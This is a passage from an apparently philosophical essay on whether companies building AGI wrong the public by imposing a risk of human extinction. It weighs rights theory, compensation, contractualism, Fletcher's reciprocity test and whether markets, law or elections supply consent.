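The infringement might still be justifiable, because many rights theorists think a strong enough reason can override a right. In *Risk and Rights*, for example, Steigleder (2012) weighs the rights of people in danger against the rights of those who want to act. Under Thomson's rule, a right can be overridden only if at least one person would gain sufficiently more than the right-holder would lose, so small benefits to many people can't be added up. This protects Ann from the headache sufferers, but the rule is easy to satisfy in case A. A dying patient whom the new model would cure gains much more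 than any one person loses through a 1% chance of death. Because the rule compares her with the others one at a time, it makes no difference that there are eight billion of them. A rights theorist who wants to condemn the company has to explain why the number of people matters here when it didn't in Ann's case.

People also differ in how much risk they are willing to accept. A research project at Stockholm University proposes that the strength of a right against risk should depend on the right-holder's attitude to risk. If so, Aaronson's willingness to accept a 2% chance of extinction has no bearing on what a company may do to someone more cautious. But a company can't vary the risk of extinction from person to person, so if it had to respect the most cautious person on Earth, that person would again have something close to a veto.

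### Paying for the risk

Paralysis is an especially severe problem for libertarians, because they think people have very strong rights over their own bodies and property. Sobel, in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, says that rights this strong would forbid even very mild pollution and planes flying overhead, and so would threaten the liberty they are meant to protect. Some libertarians reply that only direct threats violate rights, not accidental risks, but this would excuse Beth as well as the people building AGI.

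Nozick's compromise lets people impose some risks as long as they compensate the victims. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) develops a case that shows the appeal of this. Ten million people live under flight paths but never fly, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being hit by debris from a plane during their lives. One of them, an Amish farmer named Jeb, loses an arm. Banning air travel seems extreme, and so does leaving Jeb with nothing. If the airline has to pay him, the flights can continue and the people who gain from them bear more of the cost.

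The airline can pay after the accident because Jeb is still alive, and so is the airline. Extinction would leave neither a victim to receive compensation nor a company to pay it. A law that made AI companies liable only after the harm occurred would therefore do nothing to deter them from causing extinction, since no court would survive to enforce it. (Ordinary deaths raise a milder version of the problem. Nobody can compensate a pedestrian who has died, but a driver's insurer can pay her family.)

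The company could instead pay everyone in advance for bearing the risk. Suppose $10,000 is a fair price for a 1% chance of death. That values a life at $1 million, while regulators in the United States typically use more than $10 million. Paying eight billion people would cost $80 trillion, well over half of what the world produces in a year. The company would also choose the price, and someone who would refuse $10,000, or any sum, would get the money and the risk anyway.

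*Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* proposes that the authorities stop people from imposing risks they lack the money or insurance to cover, just as they stop people from stealing. No insurer could pay out after an extinction, so the rule is meant to make companies either pay a premium beforehand or not go ahead. The post concedes that risk is harder to police than theft. To set the premium, an insurer would have to estimate the probability of extinction, on which Hubinger and LeCun disagree.

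*Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes a stricter principle for harms that can be repaired but that money can't make up for. Under this principle, it is wrong to risk such a harm if the damage would exceed what people could realistically repair. The principle is meant to help when both the odds and the right moral theory are uncertain, because it is often easier to see that nobody could repair a disaster than to estimate how likely it is. A principle of this kind clearly rules out risking extinction. But a fatal car crash is beyond repair too, so anyone who extends the principle to death has to add a condition about probability, which brings back the threshold problem.

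On the compensation view, the company in case A wrongs people unless it pays them beforehand, which no company could afford to do. Nozick himself doubted that payment was always enough. He thought people would fear some acts even if they were certain to be compensated, and that this fear was a reason to prohibit those acts. Acts that risk human extinction seem to be obvious examples.

### Justifying the risk to each person

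Contractualists ask whether the company could justify its conduct to each person. According to T. M. Scanlon, who developed the theory, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, and different people's objections can't be added together. In Endörfer's example, we could spare ten million people slight discomfort by killing Bob. Killing him is wrong because none of the ten million has an objection remotely as strong as his.

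In this example, Bob would certainly die. When death is only possible, contractualists disagree about how strong an objection to it is. Ex ante contractualists judge people's prospects before the act, so they discount a possible death by its improbability. A one-in-a-million chance of losing an arm is then a very weak objection, so they permit air travel. Ex post contractualists look at the expected outcome. They know that somebody will lose an arm, even if they don't know who, so they give that person's objection its full strength. This seems to rule out air travel and much else. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that the principles contractualists have devised for a handful of odd cases either are aggregation by another name or would "rule out all action" when extended to ordinary risky conduct.

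Johann Frick, the leading defender of the ex ante view, supports it with a vaccine case, which Rüger sets out. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine is certain to save them all but will leave each with one paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of dying. If a healthy life is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the safe vaccine gives each child 8 and the risky one gives each an expected 9.99. Anyone who cared only about one particular child would choose the risky vaccine for her, whichever child it was. Ex post contractualists have to choose the safe vaccine, because they expect the risky one to kill about a thousand children.

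Frick's argument may be the best one the builders have. If AGI improved everybody's prospects, a company could tell each person that it had acted in her own interest. The improvement needn't be very large. In case A, each person's chance of surviving falls from 91% to 90%. If a survivor's remaining life became about 1.1% better or longer (0.91 ÷ 0.90), her prospects would be as good as before. For a child with 75 years ahead of her, that is roughly ten extra months. This calculation counts death only as lost years, and people who care about their children or about humanity's survival would ask for a larger improvement, which a model that cured several common diseases might plausibly provide.

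However, some people might not benefit. Suppose the farmer who has never used a computer gains nothing from the new model and faces an extra 1% chance of death. He has a real objection. Ex ante contractualists compare it with the strongest objection to withholding the model, which might come from a patient whose chance of surviving an illness would rise by 20 percentage points. If the two have similar amounts of life to lose, the patient's claim is stronger, and the company may go ahead even though the farmer only loses. A more cautious version of the theory would let regulators permit a risky activity only if nobody could expect to be worse off, so the company would first have to find a way to offset the farmer's expected loss.

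The patient's claim also depends on the alternatives. Contractualists think rejecting a principle is unreasonable only if every alternative would burden somebody much more. If a specialised medical AI could cure her without endangering everyone, the farmer can reasonably insist on that. So the ex ante verdict on case A depends on how the benefits are spread and whether there is a safer way to get them.

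Rüger thinks contractualists should reject the ex ante view, at least in Frick's version. In his main example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. You must let him shoot either at the weakest box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with scars that lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, every contractualist says you should save her. But if the boxes are opaque, any hostage might be in the weak one, and each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Ex ante contractualists must then sacrifice whoever is in the weak box, simply because nobody can see inside it. Rüger says they have in effect added up 25 small harms to outweigh a death, which contractualism was supposed to forbid.

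The objection has less force against a risk of extinction, where nobody is secretly in the weak box while others are safe, than against the risk of smaller AI disasters, which would kill some people and spare others. Endörfer's complaint about compensation also applies mainly to these smaller disasters. If the loss of an arm calls for $1 million, an ex ante contractualist can justify paying one dollar to each of the ten million people under the flight paths, but not paying Jeb any more once the debris hits him, which Endörfer calls callous.

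*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* defends a third view, which discounts objections by objective risk rather than by the risk we perceive because we lack information. This could matter a lot for AGI, because a model's design may already settle whether it will turn on people, and the company's 1% estimate may only reflect its ignorance. Everyone's objection would then be either close to full strength or close to nothing, and the company wouldn't know which. It could no longer defend itself by saying the risk to each person was small.

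James Lenman pays more attention to how the person imposing the risk behaves. Roughly, he thinks she can justify herself to those she endangers if she takes reasonable precautions for their safety. Endörfer quotes a similar condition from Rahul Kumar, who would permit air travel if airlines exercised due care and compensated anyone they injured. The verdict on case A then depends on what the company did to make its model safe. A company that cut its testing short to beat a rival would fail this test. A company that took every known precaution and still acknowledged a 1% risk is harder to judge, because sometimes the only reasonable precaution is not to go ahead, as when a driver's brakes have failed.

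### Sharing the risks and benefits fairly

Hansson tries to keep a right against risk without giving everyone a veto. He says that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving fits well because nearly everybody gains from being able to travel, even though each driver endangers the others. Russian roulette is not part of such a system. Driving would also pass George Fletcher's legal test, which is whether people impose similar risks on one another.

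In case A the company currently fails Hansson's test, because nothing ensures that the people it endangers will get a fair share of the model's benefits. It could come closer to passing by sharing those benefits widely. An ex ante contractualist might be satisfied once everyone was slightly better off in expectation, but Hansson also requires the system to be fair. If shareholders became enormously rich while the farmer gained just enough to cover his risk, he could still complain that the system was unfair.

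It is hard to decide what counts as the system that is supposed to benefit people in return for the risk. A defender of the builders could say that AI is part of modern technology, which has made almost everyone healthier and richer, and that its dangers come with those benefits. Defining the system that broadly would make the test excuse nearly any new technology, while a narrow definition would forbid flying planes over people who never use them. The broad definition is particularly doubtful here, because a catastrophe would destroy the system that was supposed to provide the benefits.

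Some philosophers think sharing the benefits isn't enough. Douglas et al. (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, distinguish the people who decide about a risk, those who benefit from it and those exposed to it, though one person may belong to more than one group. They then ask whether the relationships between these groups involve domination, which in republican political theory means being subject to power one can't control. In case A, the company belongs to all three groups, while the farmer is only exposed.

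Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, begin with Chandler, Arizona, where in 2018 residents slashed the tyres of Google's experimental self-driving taxis, threw rocks at them and waved guns, partly because they feared that the trials were making their streets unsafe. The prospect that self-driving cars would eventually save lives in Chandler could satisfy Hansson, but it wouldn't answer a complaint about domination, because the residents still had no say. On this view, the verdict on case A depends on whether the people in danger have any effective control over the company, however generous the benefits.

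### When everyone dies together

Extinction risk is also unusual because it is fully correlated, meaning that everyone dies or nobody does. In case A, each person has an extra 1% chance of dying, and there is only an extra 1% chance that anyone dies. Under the flight paths, each person's risk is largely independent of everyone else's, so with enough people somebody is almost certain to suffer.

This creates a serious problem for ex post contractualism. Endörfer says that people can object at full strength to a foreseeable harm, which he defines both as one that each of *n* people has roughly a one-in-*n* chance of suffering and as one that at least one person is nearly certain to suffer. These definitions match fairly well when the risks are independent. In Jeb's case, the expected number of injuries is ten, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. In case A, the definitions don't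 match at all, because each person's extra risk is 80 million times greater than one in eight billion, but there is a 99% chance that nobody dies from it.

If a harm is foreseeable only when it is nearly certain, ex post contractualists may discount everyone's objection to case A, just as their ex ante opponents do. They would then forbid an airline that was sure to injure one farmer but might permit a company to risk every life on Earth. That is hard to accept, and it suggests that the ex post view depends on risks being independent more than its defenders notice.

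One possible way out is that contractualists judge principles for everyone to follow, not just single acts. Suppose a principle allowed any company to add one percentage point of risk whenever it trained a new model. The risks would accumulate as Häggström describes, making extinction about 95% likely after 300 models if each risk were independent. Deaths would then be foreseeable in Endörfer's stronger sense, and everyone could reject the principle at full strength. The company would presumably answer that it wants permission only for its own model. But its rivals can say the same, and a principle that favours one of them needs a reason to do so.

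A 10% chance that everyone dies has the same expected death toll, 800 million, as the certain death of a randomly chosen 10% of people, but the theories don't treat the two alike.

| Theory | Which is worse? |
|---|---|
| Expected value, counting only people alive now | Neither |
| Expected value, counting future people too | The gamble with everyone's life |
| Ex ante contractualism, if nobody knows who will die | Neither |
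| Ex ante contractualism, if the victims are known | The certain deaths |
| Ex post contractualism | The certain deaths |

The contractualist answers have some merit. A plan that is sure to kill 800 million people gives each victim an overwhelming complaint, whereas the gamble will probably kill nobody. But survivors of the first plan could mourn the dead, punish whoever was responsible and have children. If the gamble goes wrong, humanity ends, and contractualists have trouble counting that as a loss beyond the individual deaths because they admit only objections that individuals can make on their own behalf. People who would never be born can't object, and those who will be born into the world AI leaves can have objections but can't bargain with the company or accept its money today. A contractualist can count extinction itself only indirectly, through the wishes of living people who want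 humanity to continue.

Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* argues that contractualism favours giving money to the Against Malaria Foundation over reducing existential risk. A donation to prevent extinction lowers each person's chance of death by a tiny amount, whereas a bed net can greatly improve a particular child's prospects. Even if that is right about donors, it doesn't excuse the company in case A, which raises each person's chance of death by one percentage point. For most healthy young adults, that is many times their ordinary chance of dying in a given year.

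## Checking whether the risk is reciprocal

Ordinary driving seems acceptable partly because drivers endanger one another. If the risk from AGI were reciprocal in this way, premise 2 of the parity argument would lose most of its force, because people would only be facing a danger of the kind they create themselves. The best-known account of when this reply works is in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), by the legal scholar George Fletcher, which deals with the law of accidents.

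Fletcher argues that an injured person has a right to compensation if her injury comes from a nonreciprocal risk, which is a risk "greater in degree and different in order" from those she imposes on the person who injured her. If the two impose roughly equal risks on each other, neither owes the other anything when an accident happens. He bases this rule on a right to equal security, which gives each person as much safety from risk as is compatible with the same safety for everyone else. A person who joins in a risky activity waives some of that security.

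### Cars, aircraft and a burst reservoir

Two people driving normally impose reciprocal risks, so if they collide, neither has to pay. A careless driver does have to pay, because he puts others in more danger than they put him in. Fletcher thinks motoring as a whole imposes a nonreciprocal risk on pedestrians, even when everybody drives well, because someone on foot is little threat to a car. He treats aircraft the same way. Two planes flying near each other impose reciprocal risks, but a plane also endangers people in the houses below, who pose no similar danger to it.

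One of the two cases he discusses most fully is *Rylands v Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868. (The Fletcher in the case ran a coal mine and isn't the scholar.) Water from a reservoir on Rylands's land broke through an old mine shaft and flooded the mine next door. Rylands was entitled to build the reservoir, and only his contractors had been careless, but he still had to pay. The scholar's explanation is that Rylands had brought a danger into coal country that the miners weren't used to and didn't create themselves. On this view, he would have owed nothing in textile country, where mills, dams and reservoirs were common and the neighbours would all have been threatening one another with floods.

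Whether a risk is reciprocal depends on which group of people we consider. Keeping a dog is a reciprocal risk in society at large. Driving is reciprocal among drivers, and even careless driving might be reciprocal among careless drivers. The choice of group will matter for companies racing each other to build AGI.

Fletcher doesn't think people should be able to stop every nonreciprocal risk. Society may need reservoirs and airlines, so he lets their operators continue as long as they pay for the injuries they cause. His argument therefore gives critics of AGI builders only limited support. But he calls compensation a "surrogate" for equal security, and compensation is impossible after human extinction. In that case, either the right to equal security has no remedy or prevention is the only remedy. The second conclusion fits the purpose of the right better, though it goes beyond his argument.

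Fletcher also accepts two excuses, compulsion and unavoidable ignorance. In one of his examples, a gunman threatens a cab driver, who jumps out and leaves the cab moving near a crowd. The driver has taken an unreasonable risk, but nobody could fairly expect him to stay. An AI company might similarly say that competition has forced it to race. But people who created the emergency themselves can't use this excuse, and the companies joined the race voluntarily. Companies whose own staff publish estimates of the danger can't plead ignorance either. On Fletcher's account, even a good excuse wouldn't make the risk permissible. The victim would keep her right to compensation in principle, though she couldn't collect it from the company.

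### Disputes about the test

Fletcher's main opponents think the law should weigh costs against benefits. Under the American judge Learned Hand's formula, a person is careless if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If a $100 repair would remove a 1% chance of a $20,000 accident, the expected loss is $200, so skipping the repair is careless. If the repair costs $300, the owner may skip it, and anyone he injures gets nothing. Looking back on his article in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Fletcher (1986) called his own approach Kantian and this one utilitarian. He gives the example of a streetcar company that knows its cars sometimes jump the tracks but would have to raise fares to prevent it, and wonders why the passengers should benefit at the expense of the people the cars hit.

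On the cost-benefit view, it doesn't matter whether a risk is reciprocal. A defender of the builders can take that view and argue that AI's benefits outweigh its dangers, but then the comparison with drivers who endanger each other doesn't support the argument.

A more awkward problem is how to count and classify risks, and Fletcher admits that he has no precise method. A dog presumably offsets a neighbour's cat, but does a car offset a bicycle? Does everyone in a farming district have to spray crops from the air before the risk counts as reciprocal, or is half enough? Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, thinks these difficulties are fatal. If one neighbour keeps an ocelot (a wildcat that pounces from high places) and another hangs heavy safes over the pavement, their risks differ under one description, but under another both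 are "risks from above", as is the risk from playing golf. The owner of a pit bull seems to impose a nonreciprocal risk on a neighbour who keeps only goldfish, until we count the neighbour's pond, tractor and store of poison.

The objection is good when the risks are close in size, but it matters much less in case A, where the company gives everyone an extra 1% chance of death. The farmer who has never used a computer may still put the company's directors at some risk by driving his truck or burning stubble. But even if everything he does gave each director a one-in-a-million chance of death, the company's risk to him would be 10,000 times greater, however his activities were sorted into types.

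Hurd also doubts that risks exist independently of what people know. If physical laws determine everything, a bullet that misses was always going to miss, and a "risk" only expresses somebody's ignorance. We then have to choose whose estimate to use, which is difficult when Hubinger and LeCun disagree so widely about AI. It is probably fairest to judge a builder by its own estimate. A company that privately believes it is adding a 1% risk of extinction can't defend itself by citing a sceptic it doesn't believe. But if the sceptic is right, the actual danger may be no worse than many others people put up with.

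Her third complaint is that if unequal risk wrongs people, those who impose it should be "taxed for risks, not sued for harms", yet accident law requires a harm before anyone pays. She offers this as a reason to reject Fletcher's theory. For extinction, though, taxing risk is something of an advantage, because a government can collect a tax before any harm occurs.

Keating (2000), in *Distributive and Corrective Justice in the Tort Law of Accidents*, keeps reciprocity but builds it into a theory of fair cooperation. Risks are fully reciprocal when they are equal in probability and gravity and people impose them for equally good reasons. Everyone then gives up equal security and gains equal freedom. Nonreciprocal risks can also be fair, but only if allowing them leaves potential victims, including those who gain least, better off in the long run than forbidding them would. The people who impose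 the risk must also compensate anyone they injure. Keating (2025), in *Reasonableness and Risk*, denies that this compensation is merely a price for permission to injure people. He calls imposing the risk a conditional wrong, meaning that a company acts wrongly if it injures someone and doesn't pay.

Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, rejects reciprocity as a basis for compensation. He argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. In case A, both seem to count against the company. It could decline to train the model, while the farmer cannot avoid the danger, and the company's shareholders stand to gain much more than he does. So even someone who agrees with Slavny has little reason to compare the company with an ordinary driver.

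### Applying it to pairs

To test whether a risk is reciprocal, we need to identify:

1. who imposes it and who has to bear it;
2. what kind of risk each imposes on the other, and how large it is;
3. who shares in the benefits.

The answers depend on which two parties we compare.

In case A, the risk runs almost entirely one way, from the company to the public, as the farmer example shows. The company also gets most of the benefits, unless it shares them much more widely than companies usually do. This is the clearest nonreciprocal case, and the parity argument relies on it.

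Two rival AGI companies of similar size and caution impose much the same risk on each other and hope for the same profits, so neither can fairly complain that the other endangers its staff. But that doesn't justify the risk they impose on the public, just as two people racing cars down a high street can't justify endangering pedestrians because they endanger each other equally. Hurd points out that speeding on a Californian freeway might count as reciprocal simply because so many drivers do it, so reciprocity can excuse reckless people for the risks they impose on each other.

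The firm in case C therefore can't justify disabling its rivals' computers by pointing to the danger its rivals pose to it, because it has been imposing the same danger on them. It would have to argue that it was protecting the public. The attack itself isn't a reciprocal risk. Fletcher treats a deliberate assault as a sudden increase in risk aimed at a particular victim, which puts it outside the risks that people engaged in a dangerous activity ordinarily impose on each other.

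**The United States and China.** As long as both countries allow their companies to race, the risk between the two governments is roughly reciprocal. It is less reciprocal if one country's companies are much further ahead or much less careful. Keating's requirement of equally good reasons is probably met as well, since each government can say it continues because it fears what the other would do with superintelligence. Although this removes the governments' complaints against each other, it doesn't remove their citizens' complaints. A nurse in Ohio and a nurse in Sichuan, for example, don't endanger each other with AI.

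**Countries with and without AI companies.** A country with no AI company resembles the house under the flight path. But Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Netherlands makes machines that chip factories need, so both contribute to the risk and profit from it. Pakistan isn't racing to build AGI, but it has nuclear weapons, and a nuclear war in South Asia could cause famine far away. If we add up every kind of risk, as Hurd thinks we would have to, Pakistan's position looks more reciprocal than Bolivia's, though most countries are more like Bolivia.

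**Heavy users of AI and non-users.** Customers help fund the AI race, so they might share responsibility for its risk. Suppose we divide the risk from the company in case A equally among its 800 million customers. Each customer then adds one in 80 billion to any particular non-user's chance of death. Each customer's share of the company's 80 million expected deaths is a tenth of a death, probably more than the average driver causes in a lifetime. This division is artificial, since one cancelled subscription might make no difference. Still, non-users impose no comparable risk on customers, so the risk isn't reciprocal.

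It would be harsh to treat the customers as wrongdoers for this. Keating (1997) takes a milder approach in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, arguing that everyone who benefits from an enterprise, including its customers, should share the cost of the accidents that come with it. When the company can be made to pay, higher prices automatically pass some of that cost to customers. Each customer's part in the risk is also much smaller than the company's, so using a chatbot doesn't cancel a person's complaint against the people who built it.

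### Three defences

The risk isn't reciprocal just because the builders would die too, a point their defenders sometimes raise. A pilot usually dies when his plane hits a house, but the family inside never endangered him. Nor is it enough that the chief executive and the farmer would be equally secure, as defenders could also argue. Fletcher's principle requires as much security as people can have on equal terms. If everyone faces a 10% risk, their security is equal, but it would also be equal at 4%, the level after the treaty in case B. The builders also have a freedom that the farmer lacks in practice, because he can't spend billions of dollars training a dangerous model.

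Another defence is that everyone gains from technology. That may be true, but a shared benefit doesn't make a risk reciprocal. Keating's example is a petrol tanker, which could explode and kill people nearby. Many people in Manhattan don't drive, and hardly any of them will ever need to send a tanker through the streets, but they still benefit from the taxis and deliveries that depend on the petrol. The risk is nonreciprocal, and the benefits help to make it fair.

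AI might bring enough benefit to pass the part of Keating's test that concerns benefits. In case A, a survivor's remaining life would have to become about 1.1% better or longer to make up for the added risk, for the farmer as well as the patient with a curable disease. The requirement to compensate is harder to meet. Keating treats payment as a condition for carrying on the activity legitimately, but only so far as money can repair the harm. If a company may skip payment whenever payment is impossible, the condition has no effect on the risk of extinction. Otherwise, no company can legitimately impose that risk, whatever the benefits.

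People also say that modern life is full of large risks that nobody agreed to. This is true, which makes it the most serious of the three defences. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year. At that rate, someone who lives to 73 has roughly a 1% chance of dying in traffic, the same as the extra risk in case A. Many people accept the traffic risk but would be horrified by the risk in case A, so they need a way to distinguish them.

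| Activity | Who endangers whom | Do the people in danger impose a similar risk? | Worst realistic outcome | Can they opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Drivers endanger one another and people on foot | Other drivers do; pedestrians don't | Several deaths in one crash | Partly, by avoiding busy roads |
| Nuclear power | A plant's operator endangers people nearby and downwind | Rarely | A region unsafe to live in for decades | By moving, at a cost |
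| Research that makes pathogens more dangerous | A few laboratories endanger anyone an escaped germ could reach | No | A pandemic that kills many millions | Hardly |
| Greenhouse emissions | Nearly everyone endangers nearly everyone, in very unequal amounts | Partly | Severe warming that lasts for centuries | No |
| Building AGI, on the builders' own estimates | A few companies endanger everyone | No | Human extinction | No |

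### Ordinary and extraordinary risks

As the 1% figure shows, the size of the risk to each person doesn't distinguish driving from case A, but the amount of risk each party imposes does. The average driver causes well under one death in a lifetime of driving, whereas the company causes 80 million in expectation by training a single model. The traffic risk also comes from many drivers over seven decades, and most adults in rich countries are among them. Because the test compares what two parties do to each other, it doesn't need to specify when a risk becomes extraordinary. This is an advantage over a right that applies only above a fixed level of risk, since there is no natural place to set that level between a fraction of a death and 80 million.

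Differences in kind are less reliable. One of the judges in *Rylands* called the reservoir a "non-natural" use of the land, which Fletcher takes to mean that it was out of place in that community. But what counts as out of place changes over time. Cars were once alarming novelties, and training AI models may come to seem as normal as building dams in textile country. If familiarity were enough, an industry could make its risks acceptable just by imposing them for long enough. The better reading is that the textile owners owe each other nothing because each has a reservoir, so a farmer downstream who has none should still be compensated.

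Reversibility gives a clearer distinction, which depends on whether anyone survives to respond to the harm. A road death is as final for the victim as extinction would be, but other people survive it, and they can compensate her family, redesign the junction and decide to drive more slowly. People could do at least some of this after a reactor accident, a pandemic or decades of warming, but none of it after extinction. The same objection would apply to pathogen research if an engineered germ could plausibly kill everyone, and anyone who condemns AGI's builders on this ground should be willing to condemn such research too.

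AGI is similar to greenhouse emissions in that people can't opt out of the risk. Someone on a low-lying Pacific island who has never owned a car can't escape the rising sea, and her own emissions are tiny beside those of the average American. Many people already think the islanders have a justified complaint, so comparing AGI to emissions does little to defend its builders.

Nuclear power is a better precedent. People living near a reactor impose far less risk on its operator than it imposes on them, yet many countries allow reactors, and plenty of people think they are right to. They consider a reactor acceptable because a public body has licensed it, limits the risk and can shut it down, not because the neighbours are dangerous too. An AI company using the same defence needs to show that the public has authorised what it is doing.

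## Checking whether legality, markets and elections supply consent

If the public had authorised the builders' work, as it authorises nuclear reactors through a regulator, premise 2 of the parity argument would matter much less. Defenders of the builders can point to several possible sources of consent. People use AI and pay for it, investors fund it, the law allows it, and voters choose the governments that could forbid it.

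### From individual vetoes to collective decisions

A surgeon has to explain the risks of an operation, and the patient can refuse. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that this lets one non-expert overrule many expert physicians. The rule works partly because the surgeon can leave an unwilling patient alone and still operate on the next one. An AI company can't limit the risk to people who accept it, so under the same rule, one refusal would stop the project for everyone, including a dying patient who would gladly take the risk.

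Hansson thinks informed consent doesn't suit large projects, partly because of his dilemma about vetoes. He also thinks that nobody can list exactly who is affected, and that asking for consent invites people to accept or reject a finished plan when they should have helped to shape it.

Häggström agrees that the medical model doesn't transfer, but denies that this lets companies go ahead without asking. He thinks they need "democratically legitimate collective consent", which would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who understood that risk. In August 2025 he wrote that none of this existed.

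Collective authorisation is therefore the more realistic standard. Roughly, it requires a public body with the right to act for the people in danger to know about the risk, have the power to refuse it, and decide to allow it. Someone who opposed that decision still wouldn't have consented, so premise 2 would remain literally true. But her complaint would be like that of a citizen who voted against a new motorway, and much weaker than a complaint against a company that asked nobody.

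Critics of the builders who demand everyone's permission for case A have to demand it for the treaty in case B too. The signatures of a few dozen governments would not be enough, even if the critics favor the treaty.

### Using AI, buying it and investing in it

More than a billion people now use chatbots every week. In *Objection 1* (2024), Vox reporter Sigal Samuel gives three reasons to think that using them doesn't amount to consent. Many users don't know about AI's downsides, such as the energy it consumes. Many feel they have to use it, as she feels she has to use X for her job. Even someone who freely agrees to use a particular AI system hasn't agreed to the larger project of building AGI.

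The first two reasons are fairly weak. Ignorance about electricity has little to do with extinction, and users probably know more about the danger of extinction now than they did in 2024, since Coxon's resignation post alone had over 150 million views. People also make valid choices under professional pressure. Someone who learns to drive because her job requires it has still agreed to the ordinary risks of driving.

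Her third reason is much stronger. According to an article from the Prindle Institute, consent has a subject, a scope and a duration, so lending someone your car for an errand doesn't authorise every journey. Likewise, asking a chatbot to plan a holiday doesn't authorise its maker to train a far more powerful successor. Subscribers may know that their money pays for the successor, because OpenAI says openly that it is building AGI, but knowing this doesn't mean they consent to the risk. Similarly, a diner who knows that the restaurant's owner speeds home every night hasn't agreed to be put at risk by his driving.

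Most people aren't weekly users anyway. Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* describes people who carry "analog bags" of offline activities, and Californian rideshare drivers organising against self-driving cars. These people can limit AI's place in their lives, and the drivers may win new rules, but avoiding AI products wouldn't protect anyone if AGI caused human extinction.

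Purchases show that customers value AI at more than its price, but the price doesn't include the risk to other people, so purchases don't show that customers value AI at more than its full cost. In case A, each customer's share of the expected deaths is a tenth of a death. At $10 million a life, each customer would owe about $1 million, which hardly anyone would pay for a chatbot.

Investors come closer to giving informed consent, because Anthropic warns them in its share filing that advanced AI could pose existential risks. An investor who reads the warning and buys the shares anyway has arguably accepted the danger to her money and even her own life, but she can't accept it for other people.

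### What the law allows

The legality of case A doesn't settle the matter, even in a democracy. An activity can be legal because lawmakers have never considered it, because they allow anyone who follows certain rules to do it, or because a public body has examined the particular risk and approved it. The third kind of legality protects people who live near a licensed nuclear reactor, but the builders mostly have one of the first two.

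The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is good evidence that legislators have at least considered the danger, since its preamble mentions models that copy themselves. Companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents. They don't need the Commission's approval before they train or release a model, though it can order them to withdraw one. Nobody has asked the Commission to approve a model that its developers think might kill everyone. The Act therefore permits the work under conditions, but it doesn't specify what chance of extinction Europeans are willing to accept.

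State laws in the United States require even less. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). A legislature that requires a company to describe a danger hasn't agreed to it, just as a law requiring factories to report their emissions doesn't approve those emissions.

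The federal government has taken a position on AI rather than staying silent. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, President Trump's plan of March 2026 would speed up the building of data centres and override state regulation of AI.

On 29 September 2026 Trump also signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord may be the closest thing yet to explicit authorisation, because an elected president knew that companies were trying to build superintelligence and agreed terms for them to continue.

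However, the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Congress never voted on it, and it neither gives a public body the power to block a model nor limits the risk of extinction. Few people would say that nuclear plant owners had a licence because they had promised the president they would hire inspectors. It is also uncertain whether the builders' conduct is lawful, since plaintiffs in several 2026 lawsuits argue that existing law can stop frontier AI development.

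### Governments that knowingly decline to act

The best argument for the builders is that they don't need a licence. Free countries generally let people act without asking first, because people would get little done if they needed permission for everything. No parliament voted in advance to authorise the telephone or the internet. Inventors went ahead, and governments stepped in when they saw a reason to. So when an elected government knows that an activity is dangerous, could stop it and leaves it alone, it has made a decision on its citizens' behalf.

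Governments know about the danger from AI. In 2023 the United States, China and the European Union all signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In 2024 Americans elected a president whose party platform promised to repeal his predecessor's executive order on AI. He has since resisted calls to slow development because he fears China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). He has weighed one danger against another and chosen, which is what people elect presidents to do. Americans who think he chose badly can vote in November's midterm elections, and data centres are already an issue in some of the major races.

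This argument is better than critics of AGI builders usually admit. If governments have knowingly let private companies continue, then in one sense the companies aren't making the decision alone, which is what Coxon objected to.

But a government's inaction is often not a decision. In the United States Senate, 41 of the 100 members can usually block a bill that the other 59 support, so the absence of a law may only reflect deadlock. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to halt advanced AI development until a new regulator has set safety rules, and to ban superintelligence. If Congress debated the bill and voted it down, the builders would have a much better claim to authorisation than if Congress ignored it.

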